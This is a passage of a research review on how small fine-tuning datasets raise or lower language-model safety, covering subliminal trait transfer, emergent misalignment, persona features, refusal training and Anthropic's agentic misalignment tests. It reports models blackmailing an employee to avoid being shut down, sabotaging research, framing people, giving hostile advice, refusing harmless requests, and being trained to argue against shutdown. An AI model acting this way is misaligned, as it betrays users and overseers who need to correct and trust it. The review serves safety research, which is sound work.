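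*Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (2024) reports much the same for two collections of around a million examples. Almost none of the methods tested significantly beat random selection, but the study covered only methods without an outside judge model, so its results don't directly apply to AlpaGasus. Diversity mattered more than quality, and filtering by length helped reliably and took little compute. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025) used pools of up to 6 million examples and found that many methods worked less well as the selected sets grew.

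One likely reason is that a random sample keeps the pool's mix of subjects, while selecting by score can distort it. A random 9,000 examples would have included about 127 of Alpaca's 718 programming examples, but filtering by ChatGPT's grades left 85. Selection should help most when the pool contains many bad examples and few examples will be kept.

### Owls in the numbers

A filter can remove only what it can detect, and a model's output can carry traits that no one can find by reading it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Subliminal Learning*. They prompted a teacher model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. A program discarded anything that wasn't a plain list in the required format. They then fine-tuned a student, a copy of the same starting model without the owl prompt, on the remaining lists. After fine-tuning, the student named owls as its favourite animal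 far more often than before.

Harmful traits passed from teacher to student in the same way. A misaligned teacher wrote out reasoning for mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only the examples that had correct answers and looked aligned. The student trained on them still became misaligned. Neither judge models nor the researchers, who read through examples themselves, could reliably detect the traits in the data.

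The effect generally failed when teacher and student came from different base models, so the signal can't lie in the meaning of the numbers. The researchers also prove that one small enough training step on any output from the teacher moves the student towards the teacher, provided both started from the same weights. A simplified version shows why. Suppose that the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting point by a small amount Δ, and that this changes its outputs by *A*Δ, where *A* is a matrix that describes how outputs respond to weights. A student that takes a small step to reduce the squared gap between its outputs and the teacher's moves in the direction *A*ᵀ*A*Δ. The overlap between that step and Δ is

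$$\Delta^{\top}A^{\top}A\,\Delta=\lVert A\Delta\rVert^2\ge 0$$

which can't be negative, whatever the training text is about. The student picks up some of Δ as a whole, and the fondness for owls is part of Δ.

The work appeared in *Nature* in April 2026, according to Nature Asia (2026). Two months later, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argued that the effect comes from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which takes less compute than full fine-tuning. It used open models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the cause is less certain for the OpenAI models on which Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably.

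Careful filtering may not stop a hidden fault in the model that writes the answers from passing to the model trained on them. This danger is small for Alpaca, because text-davinci-003 and LLaMA have different base models. It is greater when a developer filters a model's own samples and trains the same base on them, as in repeated best-of-*n* sampling or *Constitutional AI*.

### Why current sets are larger

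Developers of open models now use far more than 1,000 demonstrations, even when they filter them. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) reports that OLMo 2 used 939,000 examples for SFT, 378,000 for DPO and 29,900 for reinforcement learning. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes training the chat version of OLMo 2's successor on 100,000 examples from an updated OLMo 2 mix, plus new material on science, using software tools and following precise instructions. The developers also replaced older answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with answers by GPT-4.1. They started from a model that had already been through SFT on worked reasoning, because that gave better results than starting from the base model.

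Much of the dataset's size comes from the range of subjects it covers. A thousand examples can teach a model to answer politely and at length, but accuracy in mathematics and programming keeps rising well beyond that number, and each further skill needs its own examples. Developers also have little reason to stop early, because machine-written answers are cheap.

SFT now also has to prepare a model for reinforcement learning, which can't reinforce successes that never occur. The bug-fixing model in *What Broke & Why* performed poorly before reinforcement learning, and its average reward stayed flat during training. If 5 percent of attempts pass, 66 percent of groups of eight attempts contain no success to learn from. If more demonstrations raised the pass rate to 20 percent, that share would fall to 17 percent.

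## Safety-Tuned LLaMAs and emergent misalignment: small datasets that raise or lower safety

A model that has learned to do what users ask will often comply with dangerous requests unless its demonstrations include refusals. LIMA's demonstrations included only 13. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) varied the number from 100 to 2,000 and found that a few hundred made a model much safer. Small datasets can also make a model less safe. In 2025, other researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 answers containing insecure code, and it began to give hostile answers to questions unrelated to code.

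### A few hundred refusals among 20,000 examples

Bianchi and colleagues randomly sampled 2,000 questions from a collection that Anthropic had paid people to write to provoke harmful replies. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered them, mostly by declining and explaining why, and the researchers checked the answers by hand. They also had GPT-3.5-Turbo rewrite each question as an instruction, so that "How do I break into a house?" became a request for a step-by-step guide. They added between 100 and 2,000 of these prompts, with their answers, to 20,000 examples from Alpaca and ran SFT on three base models. The results were similar for all three, and the figures here are for LLaMA 7B.

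The model trained without safety examples gave unsafe answers in 44 of its first 50 replies to malicious instructions. The researchers compared the other versions using a classifier trained on people's ratings of harm, from 0 to 4. Harm began to fall with only 100 safety examples, and the researchers consider 500 to 1,000 enough to reduce it substantially. The version with 500 still averaged 1.22 on malicious instructions. The exact scores mean little, because the classifier was trained only on conversations meant to provoke harm and rated many harmless replies as harmful. When the researchers retrained it with ordinary conversations added, harm still fell as the number of safety examples rose.

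The safety examples did not make the model less helpful on standard tests.

| Safety examples added | Share of training set (%) | Win rate against text-davinci-003 (%) | Reading questions correct (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 30.2 | 77.2 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 31.2 | 76.9 |
| 300 | 1.5 | 31.8 | 77.2 |
| 500 | 2.4 | 34.2 | 77.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.8 | 30.8 | 77.2 |
| 1,500 | 7.0 | 33.5 | 77.3 |
| 2,000 | 9.1 | 33.0 | 77.1 |

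The win rates come from ChatGPT's judgments on 300 prompts. Ties evidently count as half a win, since the top row's unrounded 30.17 percent is 90.5 wins out of 300. Each win rate has a standard error of almost three percentage points, so the table shows no trend.

When the researchers worded the safety examples as the original questions instead of as instructions, the model complied with malicious instructions more often. Responses also differed between requests for opinions and requests for actions. Even the model trained without safety examples would usually reject a hateful claim about migrants when asked whether it agreed, but it would write an argument for the claim when told to, so a developer who tested only its stated opinions would have thought it safe.

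### Refusing to kill weeds

Bianchi and colleagues also tested the models on 50 prompts from XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as questions about where to shoot a photo or how to kill weeds. The model trained with 2,000 safety examples responded to more than half of these prompts as if they were dangerous. With only 50 prompts, the true rate could easily be 10 points higher or lower, but the models made this mistake more often as the researchers added safety examples.

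The standard tests didn't detect these refusals, presumably because few of their prompts sound dangerous. With 2,000 safety examples, the model's win rate was 33.0 percent, slightly above where it started, even though it was refusing harmless questions about gardening and photography. In a blind comparison, two of the researchers judged the safety-tuned models' answers safer on malicious instructions but often preferred the original model's answers on XSTest.

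Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the training set had too few harmless requests containing alarming words. Nearly every prompt about breaking in or killing was paired with a refusal, so a model could fit the data perfectly by reacting to the words alone.

### STAR-1: from half a million requests to 1,000

*STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, on a small curated safety set. The researchers started with 529,816 harmful instructions from 18 existing collections and removed duplicates, which left 40,961. GPT-4o sorted these into eight categories, such as privacy and self-harm. The researchers had written a safety policy for each category, based on those of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. They gave each instruction and its matching policy to DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, which wrote its reasoning and an answer.

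GPT-4o then graded every example on whether the reply was safe, whether it applied the right rules, and whether the reasoning was sound. Only 2,368 examples, about 6 percent, got full marks on all three. To cut these to 1,000 without losing variety, a program gave each example a score equal to its source's share of the set multiplied by its category's share. An example from a source that supplied 20 percent of the set, in a category that made up 30 percent, would score 0.06. The program removed the example with the highest score, recalculated the shares and repeated. To protect rare kinds of examples, it gave a score of zero to any example whose source or category was smaller than average.

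The researchers used the 1,000 examples to fine-tune five open models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1's reasoning. Each safety figure is the average percentage of replies that a classifier judged safe across four tests. Each reasoning figure is the average score on five tests of mathematics, science, programming and general knowledge.

| Model | Safety before | Safety after | Reasoning before | Reasoning after |
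| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 1.5B | 35.8 | 90.3 | 44.2 | 43.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 45.4 | 93.3 | 60.4 | 57.4 |
| Llama 8B | 55.7 | 94.6 | 56.3 | 55.2 |
| Qwen 14B | 64.5 | 95.6 | 70.2 | 68.8 |
| Qwen 32B | 68.4 | 96.1 | 74.8 | 76.1 |

Safety rose by 40 percentage points on average, and reasoning fell by 1.1. Much of the safety gain only brings these models level with the ordinary chat versions of the same families, which scored between 80.7 and 88.0. Some reasoning losses were larger than the average. The 14-billion-parameter model, for example, lost 5.5 points each in programming and graduate-level science questions, but gained slightly in mathematics.

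Selecting examples by grade seems to have helped. At the two smallest model sizes, training on 1,000 examples with middling grades gave safety scores of 76.0 and 83.9, compared with 90.3 and 93.3 in the table. An older safety set with 40,000 examples of reasoning scored even lower, at 71.3 and 70.6. That set did not cite explicit policies, so its low scores may be due as much to the content of its reasoning as to the lack of strict filtering.

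The written reasoning also helped, but only in models that already reasoned. Removing it from the demonstrations lowered the safety scores of the three smallest reasoning models by an average of 18.5 points. Ordinary chat models became slightly safer without it. Wang and colleagues think the unfamiliar style of reasoning may have disrupted those models' existing safety training.

STAR-1 also made models refuse too many harmless requests. On XSTest, two of the fine-tuned models avoided excessive refusals only 68.9 percent of the time. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the harmful requests as harmless ones with a similar structure, then added as many as 915 of these, with helpful answers, to the training set, nearly doubling its size. The XSTest figure rose to 78.1 percent, while the safety score fell from 94.0 to 90.3. Bianchi and colleagues' diagnosis suggests this remedy, but it only partly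 solved the problem.

### Insecure code and hostile answers

Betley and colleagues found the opposite effect in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't warn of it. The model then sometimes praised Nazis, lied in answer to factual questions and gave dangerous medical advice (recounted in Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026), although the training data contained nothing of the kind.

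The measured rate of emergent misalignment depends on the questions asked. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) gives a rate of 20 percent for eight questions and 6 percent for a set of 48. Betley and colleagues chose the eight after seeing that they produced interesting behaviour but fixed the 48 in advance, so the lower figure is the better estimate.

Two controls help explain the broad misalignment. A model trained on secure answers did not show it, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause it. Betley and colleagues also found no broad misalignment when the training answers had security flaws but the users had asked for insecure code for teaching purposes, so the flaws alone were not enough either.

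The two insecure-code datasets differed in the implied intent of whoever wrote the answers. Giving flawed code to someone who wanted working code is careless or malicious, but giving it to a teacher who asked for it is helpful. Anthropic compares this to the difference between a child learning to bully and learning to play a bully in a school play.

The teaching context gives less protection than it first seemed to. Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 trained on the teaching version gave misaligned answers to test prompts that resembled its training prompts.

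Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tested the role of intent more directly in *Inoculation Prompting*. They kept the insecure answers but began each training prompt with a statement that the assistant was malicious and evil. When they removed the statement after training, the model gave far fewer misaligned answers than one trained without it. Using a similar-looking statement that users often ask for code did not help. Tan and colleagues suggest that the first statement makes the flawed answers less surprising because it describes them accurately, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its character in general.

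Some misalignment also appeared after fine-tuning on demonstrations that contained nothing harmful but expressed unusual tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Demonstrations of popular tastes had no such effect. This is hard to explain if the model simply extends bad behaviour from one subject to another. It fits better with the idea that odd answers suggest a speaker unlike the usual assistant, though it is not obvious why that speaker should be hostile.

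Emergent misalignment is also less common than the early reports implied. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but of 12 open models, only two became reliably more misaligned after training on insecure code than on secure code. Three others did so in one of two training runs. Both reliable cases had more than 200 billion parameters, which suggests that size matters, although the study included few models that large. The researchers had the models complete sentences, including one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. The version of the largest model trained on secure code had the speaker end the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code had the speaker reach for a gun.

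Schreiber and Goldstein also checked the models during training. On average, the models that became misaligned had learned 93 percent of the coding task before any measurable misalignment appeared, so stopping early avoided most of the damage. Stopping early was much less useful when the demonstrations gave reckless medical advice. All 12 models in that experiment became misaligned early in training. Part of this result comes from the test itself, which is about harming people and therefore overlaps with giving patients bad advice.

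### Toxic and sarcastic personas inside GPT-4o

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the change inside the network behind emergent misalignment. They first showed that training on data other than code could also cause it. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 wrong answers about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, and every set caused misalignment. Correct answers on the same subjects did not. After training on wrong advice about cars, the model's suggestions for making money quickly included robbing a bank.

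The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to see what had changed in the model. This is a separate network that breaks a model's internal activity into many *features*, few of which are active at once, so people can often work out what each one represents. The researchers compared about 2.1 million features before and after fine-tuning and kept the 1,000 whose activity had risen most. They then strengthened or weakened these one at a time while the model wrote answers.

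Ten features stood out. The most powerful, called the "toxic persona", responds most strongly in ordinary text to quotations from morally questionable characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. The change in its activity separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. Its activity also rose when only 5 percent of the training answers were bad, although the model still passed the misalignment test. Several of the other features respond to sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately bad advice.

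Fine-tuning on bad advice also weakens some of the model's internal features. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* described the feature whose activity fell most, which is normally active at the start of the assistant's replies and in plain explanatory writing. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1 percent in every model tested. However, suppressing such protective features in the original model often did little to make it misaligned. Apparently, a model must also take on another character to become misaligned, not just lose its usual assistant manner.

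The researchers identified the features in GPT-4o's base model, which had not yet been trained as an assistant. This supports their view that fine-tuning strengthened characters the model had already learned from pretraining text. The labels are still interpretations, made by people and a language model after reading the passages that activated each feature.

### Repair with 120 examples, or perhaps 200

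The researchers then fine-tuned the model trained on insecure code again, this time on secure code. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), the announcement of the work, reports that misalignment fell to 0 percent after 120 examples, in 30 updates of four examples each. The paper's text gives 35 updates, which would be 140 examples, but also puts the total at 120. A table in the paper gives 200 examples. Removing the misalignment therefore took between 120 and 200 examples, or 2 to 3 percent of the number that had caused it.

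Correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5 percent of answers misaligned after 35 updates. But the model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of bad behaviour had not returned to their original levels after 180 updates.

Dubiński and colleagues tried to repair misaligned models by fine-tuning them on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The models could then pass the usual tests and still misbehave in contexts that resembled the data that had made them misaligned.

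### Examples as evidence about the speaker

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose an explanation for both the safety gains and the losses. They argue that fine-tuning on a prompt and a response makes the assistant more like whichever of the base model's many characters would have given that response. In one of their examples, a model trained to use archaic names for birds later said that the United States has 38 states, which was true in the late nineteenth century.

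Bayes' rule shows how a few examples could have such a large effect. Let *A* and *B* be two possible speakers and let *D* be *n* demonstrations. The odds between the speakers become

$$\frac{P(A\mid D)}{P(B\mid D)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(y_i\mid x_i,A)}{p(y_i\mid x_i,B)}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a helpful speaker starts out a million times more likely than a malicious one, and that the malicious one is twice as likely to give each insecure answer. Twenty examples multiply the odds of a malicious speaker by 2²⁰, or about a million, which makes the two speakers about equally likely. If the user asked for insecure code to teach a class, both speakers would supply it, so no number of examples would change the odds.

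Refusals also provide evidence about the speaker. A speaker who cares about harm is much more likely to decline to help with a burglary than one who does whatever users ask, so a few hundred refusals are strong evidence of the first kind of speaker. But like URIAL's answer about torture, refusals also fit a speaker who merely reacts to certain words, and some models trained on them refuse to discuss weeds. Helpful answers to harmless requests that sound alarming rule out that speaker, which is why adding 915 such examples to STAR-1 helped.

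A mixture of good and bad data may best fit a speaker who behaves well in most situations and badly in a few. That would explain what Dubiński and colleagues found after repair.

SFT does not literally apply Bayes' rule, however. If it did, 120 secure answers could hardly have outweighed the evidence from 6,000 insecure ones. The rule also doesn't explain why most of the open models learned to write insecure code without becoming hostile, or why misalignment appeared so late in training. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. Their account predicts the direction of a change better than its size or duration.

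### Why later training can undo the gains

A model can lose the safety it gained from a small dataset when it is fine-tuned again, even for an unrelated purpose. Hawkins and colleagues found, for example, that ordinary demonstrations reversed much of the developers' work on toxicity. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) derives a reason for this from how SFT updates a model.

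Let *S* be the probability that the model's reply is aligned. At one position in the reply, let *aᵢ* be the chance that the next token is *i* in replies that turn out aligned, *bᵢ* the same for replies that don't, and *pᵢ* the chance in the new training data. If aligned and misaligned replies use different tokens at that position, and training on one token affects no others, a small update changes *S* by an amount proportional to

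$$S(1-S)\left[\sum_i (a_i-b_i)\,p_i\;-\;S\sum_i a_i^2\;+\;(1-S)\sum_i b_i^2\right]$$

The first sum is the pull of the new data, which is positive if the data resembles aligned replies. Huang and colleagues call the other two terms the rebound. They arise because SFT raises the probability of the demonstrations by lowering the probability of whatever the model currently tends to write. The more frequent and uniform a behaviour is, the more the update reduces it.

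The sums of squares measure how uniform the openings of replies are. The sum of *aᵢ*² is 1 if every safe reply opens with the same word, and 0.1 if safe replies have ten equally likely openings. Suppose that *S* is 0.9, that unsafe replies have ten equally likely openings, and that the new data favours neither kind of reply. The bracket is then −0.89 for the model with a single stock refusal and −0.08 for the one with varied refusals, so the first model loses safety about 11 times as fast.

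The researchers tested this prediction with four safety datasets, ranging from one fixed refusal template to replies in many styles. Models trained on the more varied sets reached higher safety scores and lost them more slowly. Curators therefore have reason to vary the wording of refusals as well as requests. Small sets are especially prone to this problem because their curators often aim for a consistent format, as LIMA's did.

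Huang and colleagues also found that misaligned models quickly returned to normal behaviour when trained on good data, and they attribute this to the same rebound. The rebound may not be the main reason that 120 examples repaired GPT-4o, however. In the simplified formula, it favours aligned replies only if misaligned ones are common or very uniform, and GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to a minority of questions. The direct effect of training on the new examples probably mattered more.

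The theory assumes that fine-tuning uses limited data and that the way one example affects another stays roughly constant during training. The experiments used models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and checked whether behaviour changed as predicted, but did not measure the rebound. It is unknown whether the theory holds for the much longer training of commercial models.

Earlier training also had a lasting effect that the tests didn't detect. When Huang and colleagues trained a model to be safe, let the effect wear off and then repeated the safety training, the model learned faster the second time. Models also relearned misalignment faster, so a repaired model can pass the same tests as one that was never misaligned and still be easier to misalign again.

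## Anthropic's difficult-advice dataset: demonstrations that explain their reasons

Refusals alone can't show a model whether the speaker cares about harm or only reacts to alarming words, but demonstrations that explain their reasons might. Researchers at Anthropic tried using such demonstrations to reduce harmful acts by models working as agents with tools such as email, a problem that the company's chat-based safety training had missed. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on 3 million tokens of advice to people in ethical dilemmas almost eliminated these acts in the researchers' tests. Training on ten times as much text in which the model itself resisted temptation had helped far less.

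### Blackmail, sabotage and framing

The tests grew out of Anthropic's *agentic misalignment*, a 2025 study that put models from several companies into fictional dilemmas. In the best-known one, the model handles a company's email and has the goal of serving American interests. It reads that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe it, with senior management's approval, and that he is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair. In one reply, the model called this "an ethical gray area" and then reasoned that it could no longer serve American interests if it were decommissioned. The other two tests give the model a chance to sabotage research or to frame someone for a crime. Kutasov and colleagues average the misconduct rate across the three tests.

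Anthropic had seen no such behaviour in real use. The 2025 study also found that models misbehaved less when they stated that they were being tested, so a falling rate of misbehaviour can mean that a model has become better at spotting tests. Kutasov and colleagues partly guarded against this by using Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, whose pretraining ended before the study came out, so they could not have read about the scenarios. The models might still have found the scenarios implausible.

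The researchers considered three possible explanations for the blackmail: the safety training accidentally rewarded it, training for other skills produced it as a side effect, or the safety training did not cover such situations. They favour the third. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chat without tools, and they think that in an unfamiliar setting the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about rogue AIs. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in the research-sabotage test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits that explanation.

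### Ten thousand resisted temptations

The obvious remedy was to demonstrate good behaviour in similar situations. The researchers had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios in which an assistant with a strong goal could advance it by unethical means, such as sabotaging a rival AI. They used a judge model to discard every transcript in which the assistant used such means. SFT on the remaining 10,000 or so transcripts, about 30 million tokens, cut misconduct only from 22 to 15 percent. Filtering with the reward model from Anthropic's RLHF worked even worse, probably because that model was poor at judging proper conduct in such situations.

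In many of these transcripts the assistant had ignored the temptation without weighing it. The researchers then generated new answers with ethical guidance added to the system prompt (the standing instructions before a conversation), and removed the guidance before training. The best version of this guidance described an assistant that admits uncertainty, opposes deception, and argues openly against unjust rules but leaves the final decision to people. Misconduct fell to about 3 percent, and to about 1 percent when they increased the training set to 85 million tokens.

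In the printed example without guidance, an assistant that assesses damaged boats analyzes its goals at length, then takes only a couple of sentences to refuse to sabotage a competitor. In the example with guidance, an assistant tempted to alter performance data works through why that would be falsification, agrees that the metric is unfair, and plans to object through proper channels. Both assistants behave well, so a filter based only on actions would keep both examples.

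A model can also learn a trait from filtered data, as the experiments on subliminal learning showed. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B leaked information more often in Anthropic's scenarios after training on adversarial examples of tool use, and filtering those examples did not meaningfully lower the rate. As with the resisted temptations, the model learned from more than the actions in the transcripts.

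### Six steps to a piece of advice

In the next dataset, called "difficult advice", the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight. The researchers made the dataset in six steps, and Claude wrote the text.

1. Divide Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should think and behave, into sections that separate prompts can address.
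2. Invent scenarios in which a user needs help with a difficult problem of fairly high stakes, such as a copyright dispute over AI-generated work.
3. Draft the prompt.
4. Review the prompt and improve it. The guidance for this step warns against users who introduce themselves by name or supply more background than a real person would.
5. Generate an answer, with an extra instruction to follow the constitution.
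6. Show the whole exchange to Claude alongside the relevant section of the constitution, and have it rewrite the answer to fit that section as closely as possible.

In a transcript the researchers picked at random, a security architect for a power grid complains that staff must approve any automatic defence affecting more than 10 percent of the network. Attackers are exploiting the delay, and the architect wants a higher threshold. Claude declines to name a number, because the choice belongs to people who know the grid and are responsible for it. It asks what caused an earlier automated response to cut off 47,000 customers and suggests automating only small, reversible measures. It also points out that faster approval might solve the problem without giving the software more authority.

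The table gives the average misconduct rate for Claude Sonnet 4 after training on each dataset.

| Training data | Misconduct (%) |
| --- | --- |
| None added | 22 |
| Resisted temptations, 30 million tokens | 15 |
| The same kind of scenarios, answered with ethical guidance | about 3 |
| The same, 85 million tokens | about 1 |
| Difficult advice, 3 million tokens | about 1 |
| Difficult advice without step 4 (rewriting prompts) | 2 |
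| Difficult advice without step 6 (rewriting answers) | 19 |

Kutasov and colleagues write in their introduction that the advice data reduced misconduct "to zero", but their detailed results imply a rate of about 1 percent, since they describe the rise to 19 percent without step 6 as 19-fold. The rise to 2 percent without step 4 is within the margin of error.

Without the final rewrite, training on the advice data was hardly better than no extra training. So neither the focus on ethical dilemmas nor an instruction to follow the constitution while answering was enough. The instruction's failure is odd, because similar guidance had worked well on the scenarios where the assistant faced the temptation. The advice dataset was a tenth the size, which may be part of the reason.

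The dataset has 3 million tokens, four times as many as LIMA's 750,000. The grid transcript has roughly 900 words, or perhaps 1,200 tokens. If it is typical, the whole set has about 2,500 conversations, which is still small. But LIMA trained a base model to be an assistant, whereas this dataset had to correct one weakness in Claude Sonnet 4, which had already been through Anthropic's full training and behaved well in most of these tests.

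### Reasons or better writing

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that training on the principles behind good behaviour can work better than training on the behaviour alone, and that training on both works best. The persona account of Marks, Lindsey and Olah suggests why. A principled speaker and a merely cautious one would both decline a temptation, but the principled one is more likely to give ethical reasons for declining.

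A model that has only learned to sound principled could write the same explanations. The tests here are better than those used for URIAL or LIMA because they score what the model does, such as sending a threatening email, and not how it explains itself. After training on the advice data, the model's replies in the blackmail test contained much more moral reasoning. In one reply, the model considered five options, rejected blackmail as a betrayal of basic ethics, and accepted the shutdown as a legitimate decision by the company.

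Still, the rewriting in step 6 changed more than the reasons. It probably made the answers clearer, more detailed and more consistent with one another, and it may have changed what they recommended. LIMA and AlpaGasus both showed how hard it is to separate such qualities. Prompt variety can't explain the fall from 15 to 3 percent, because the scenarios in that comparison were of the same kind. But it could explain some of the advice set's efficiency, since advice can concern any profession, while the temptation scenarios share a plot. Removing step 4 doesn't rule this out, because the earlier steps had already made the prompts varied and step 4 mainly made them more realistic.

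To separate these explanations, researchers would need to keep the prompts and recommendations fixed and vary only the justification. One version of each answer could give ethical reasons, a second could give practical reasons of the same length and polish, and a third could give only the recommendation. Using each version with both a narrow and a broad set of prompts would produce six training sets, each needing several training runs. The tests would have to cover kinds of misconduct that the researchers had not looked at while designing the data. If the practical version also reduced misconduct to 1 percent, the reduction would not depend on the reasons being ethical.

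De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) ran similar small experiments in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*. In the simplest, they trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics solutions with the final answer in a box, then asked it for things like gift ideas. It boxed 10.3 percent of these answers. When each training solution began with the model stating that it always puts its final answer in a box, it boxed 94.5 percent. The figure was 97.4 percent when the loss also excluded the boxed answer, so the model did not need training on the box itself.

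In one control, a sentence that described the question as one of a larger set, without mentioning boxes, raised the figure to 62.5 percent. With other irrelevant sentences, the figure ranged from 21.5 to 62.5 percent. The researchers have no explanation. The stated rule clearly added something, but a sentence unrelated to the behaviour could account for more than half of the gain, and Kutasov and colleagues had no comparable control. The rule is also hardly a reason, since it doesn't explain why anyone would want a box.

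De la Fuente and Conmy ran an experiment closer to Anthropic's, using concern for animals as the trait. They compared training on advice justified by animal suffering with training on the same practical recommendations justified by ordinary reasons. The first produced more concern for animals on new prompts. But a judge model scored how much concern the answers expressed, and a model trained on text without such concern would naturally express less of it. They also trained models to argue against their own shutdown, and fuller reasons strengthened this trait too. Explanations seem to strengthen whatever trait they justify, so training on bad explanations could do more harm than training on bad examples alone.

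### The risk of training on the test

The resisted-temptation data closely resembled the tests, so a model trained on it might score well only because it had learned how to behave in that kind of scenario. Kutasov and colleagues therefore also used an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers many more kinds of misbehaviour. The advice-trained model did best in the assessment's overall category for misaligned behaviour, ahead of the models trained on 30 and 85 million tokens of resisted temptations. The researchers warn that training on near-copies of a test makes misalignment harder to detect but not much rarer.

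Anthropic had taken that risk with two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the two Claude 4.6 models. The later models differ from Sonnet 4.5 in many other ways, so the comparison within a single model, Sonnet 4, is better evidence.

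The advice data was not fully independent of the test either. The pipeline started from a description of the behaviour that worried the researchers, a model's willingness to take extreme action in its own interest. The researchers also tried many versions of their datasets while tracking the same three scores. Some of the advice set's success could come from choosing the version that happened to score best, so its result on the broader assessment is more convincing than the 1 percent result.

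Optimising for a test can produce improvements that extend beyond it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods that improved scores on several safety benchmarks at once. The agents worked on ten failures, including deception and flattery, and had to preserve the model's general abilities. The best methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents had not optimised for, in longer behavioural audits, and in larger models. Using several benchmarks for each failure may have helped, because a trick that works on one is less likely to work on all of them.

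### Documents about the constitution

If a model learns more from explanations than from actions, a developer could skip the demonstrations and train on text that describes the character it wants. Kutasov and colleagues did this with *synthetic document fine-tuning*, in which a base model continues its pretraining on documents written by a language model. The documents imitate blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts that discuss the constitution, some of them critically, and have no user or assistant. Claude proposed about a hundred types of document, split these into several thousand subtypes, wrote drafts, and then revised and scored them.

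To compare documents with demonstrations, the researchers converted each set of documents into chat transcripts by having Claude write a question that a lightly reworded document would answer. Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution better and made up less about it than models trained on the transcripts, but they did only slightly better on open-ended questions about values. The researchers suggest that a model picks up facts from documents because it learned most of its facts that way in pretraining. When it is trained on a chat transcript about something it has never heard of, it may instead learn that the assistant makes things up. A similar effect could explain why Gudibande and colleagues saw accuracy fall after training models on ChatGPT's conversations.

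Training on more than 300 million tokens of documents, including some stories, also reduced the blackmail rate, from over 60 percent to 25 percent. In another experiment, a large set with more emphasis on stories reduced it from 65 to 19 percent. These figures aren't comparable to the 1 percent for the advice data, because they cover only the blackmail test and come from base models with a little general chat training, which blackmailed far more often to begin with.

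The stories show AIs behaving well and narrate their thoughts as well as their actions. None was written to target blackmail. Many depict ordinary but difficult conversations in which the AI sets boundaries or stays calm. Adding about 12,000 of them (30 million tokens) to the other documents reduced misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers don't know whether the emphasis on good mental health mattered, or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked as well.

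Outside researchers have since tested how far documents can replace demonstrations. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages, either by a charter of fairness rules or by lowest cost. They trained models on documents about all seven of the charter's clauses and then on demonstrations of five. The largest model followed the other two clauses 53 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for a model that had not been trained on documents about the charter. For a smaller model, the figures were 37 and 26 percent. The benefit shrank when the documents described those two clauses without showing any AI following them, so part of it came from demonstrations inside the documents.

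### Gains that last, and gains that wash out

Safety gains from small datasets often disappear in later training. Kutasov and colleagues checked for this by running reinforcement learning on four versions of a small Claude model. One had only general fine-tuning. The other three had trained first on constitutional documents, then on either general data, high-quality demonstrations of harmlessness, or answers about Claude's values. The advantage from the documents and the high-quality chat data lasted throughout reinforcement learning, and they report that this training added to it.

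This was an easy test, because the reinforcement learning targeted harmlessness. A developer also needs the gains to last through training for mathematics, programming and other skills. None of the four versions was trained on the advice data alone, so the result doesn't show that the gains from 3 million tokens of advice would last without training on the documents too.

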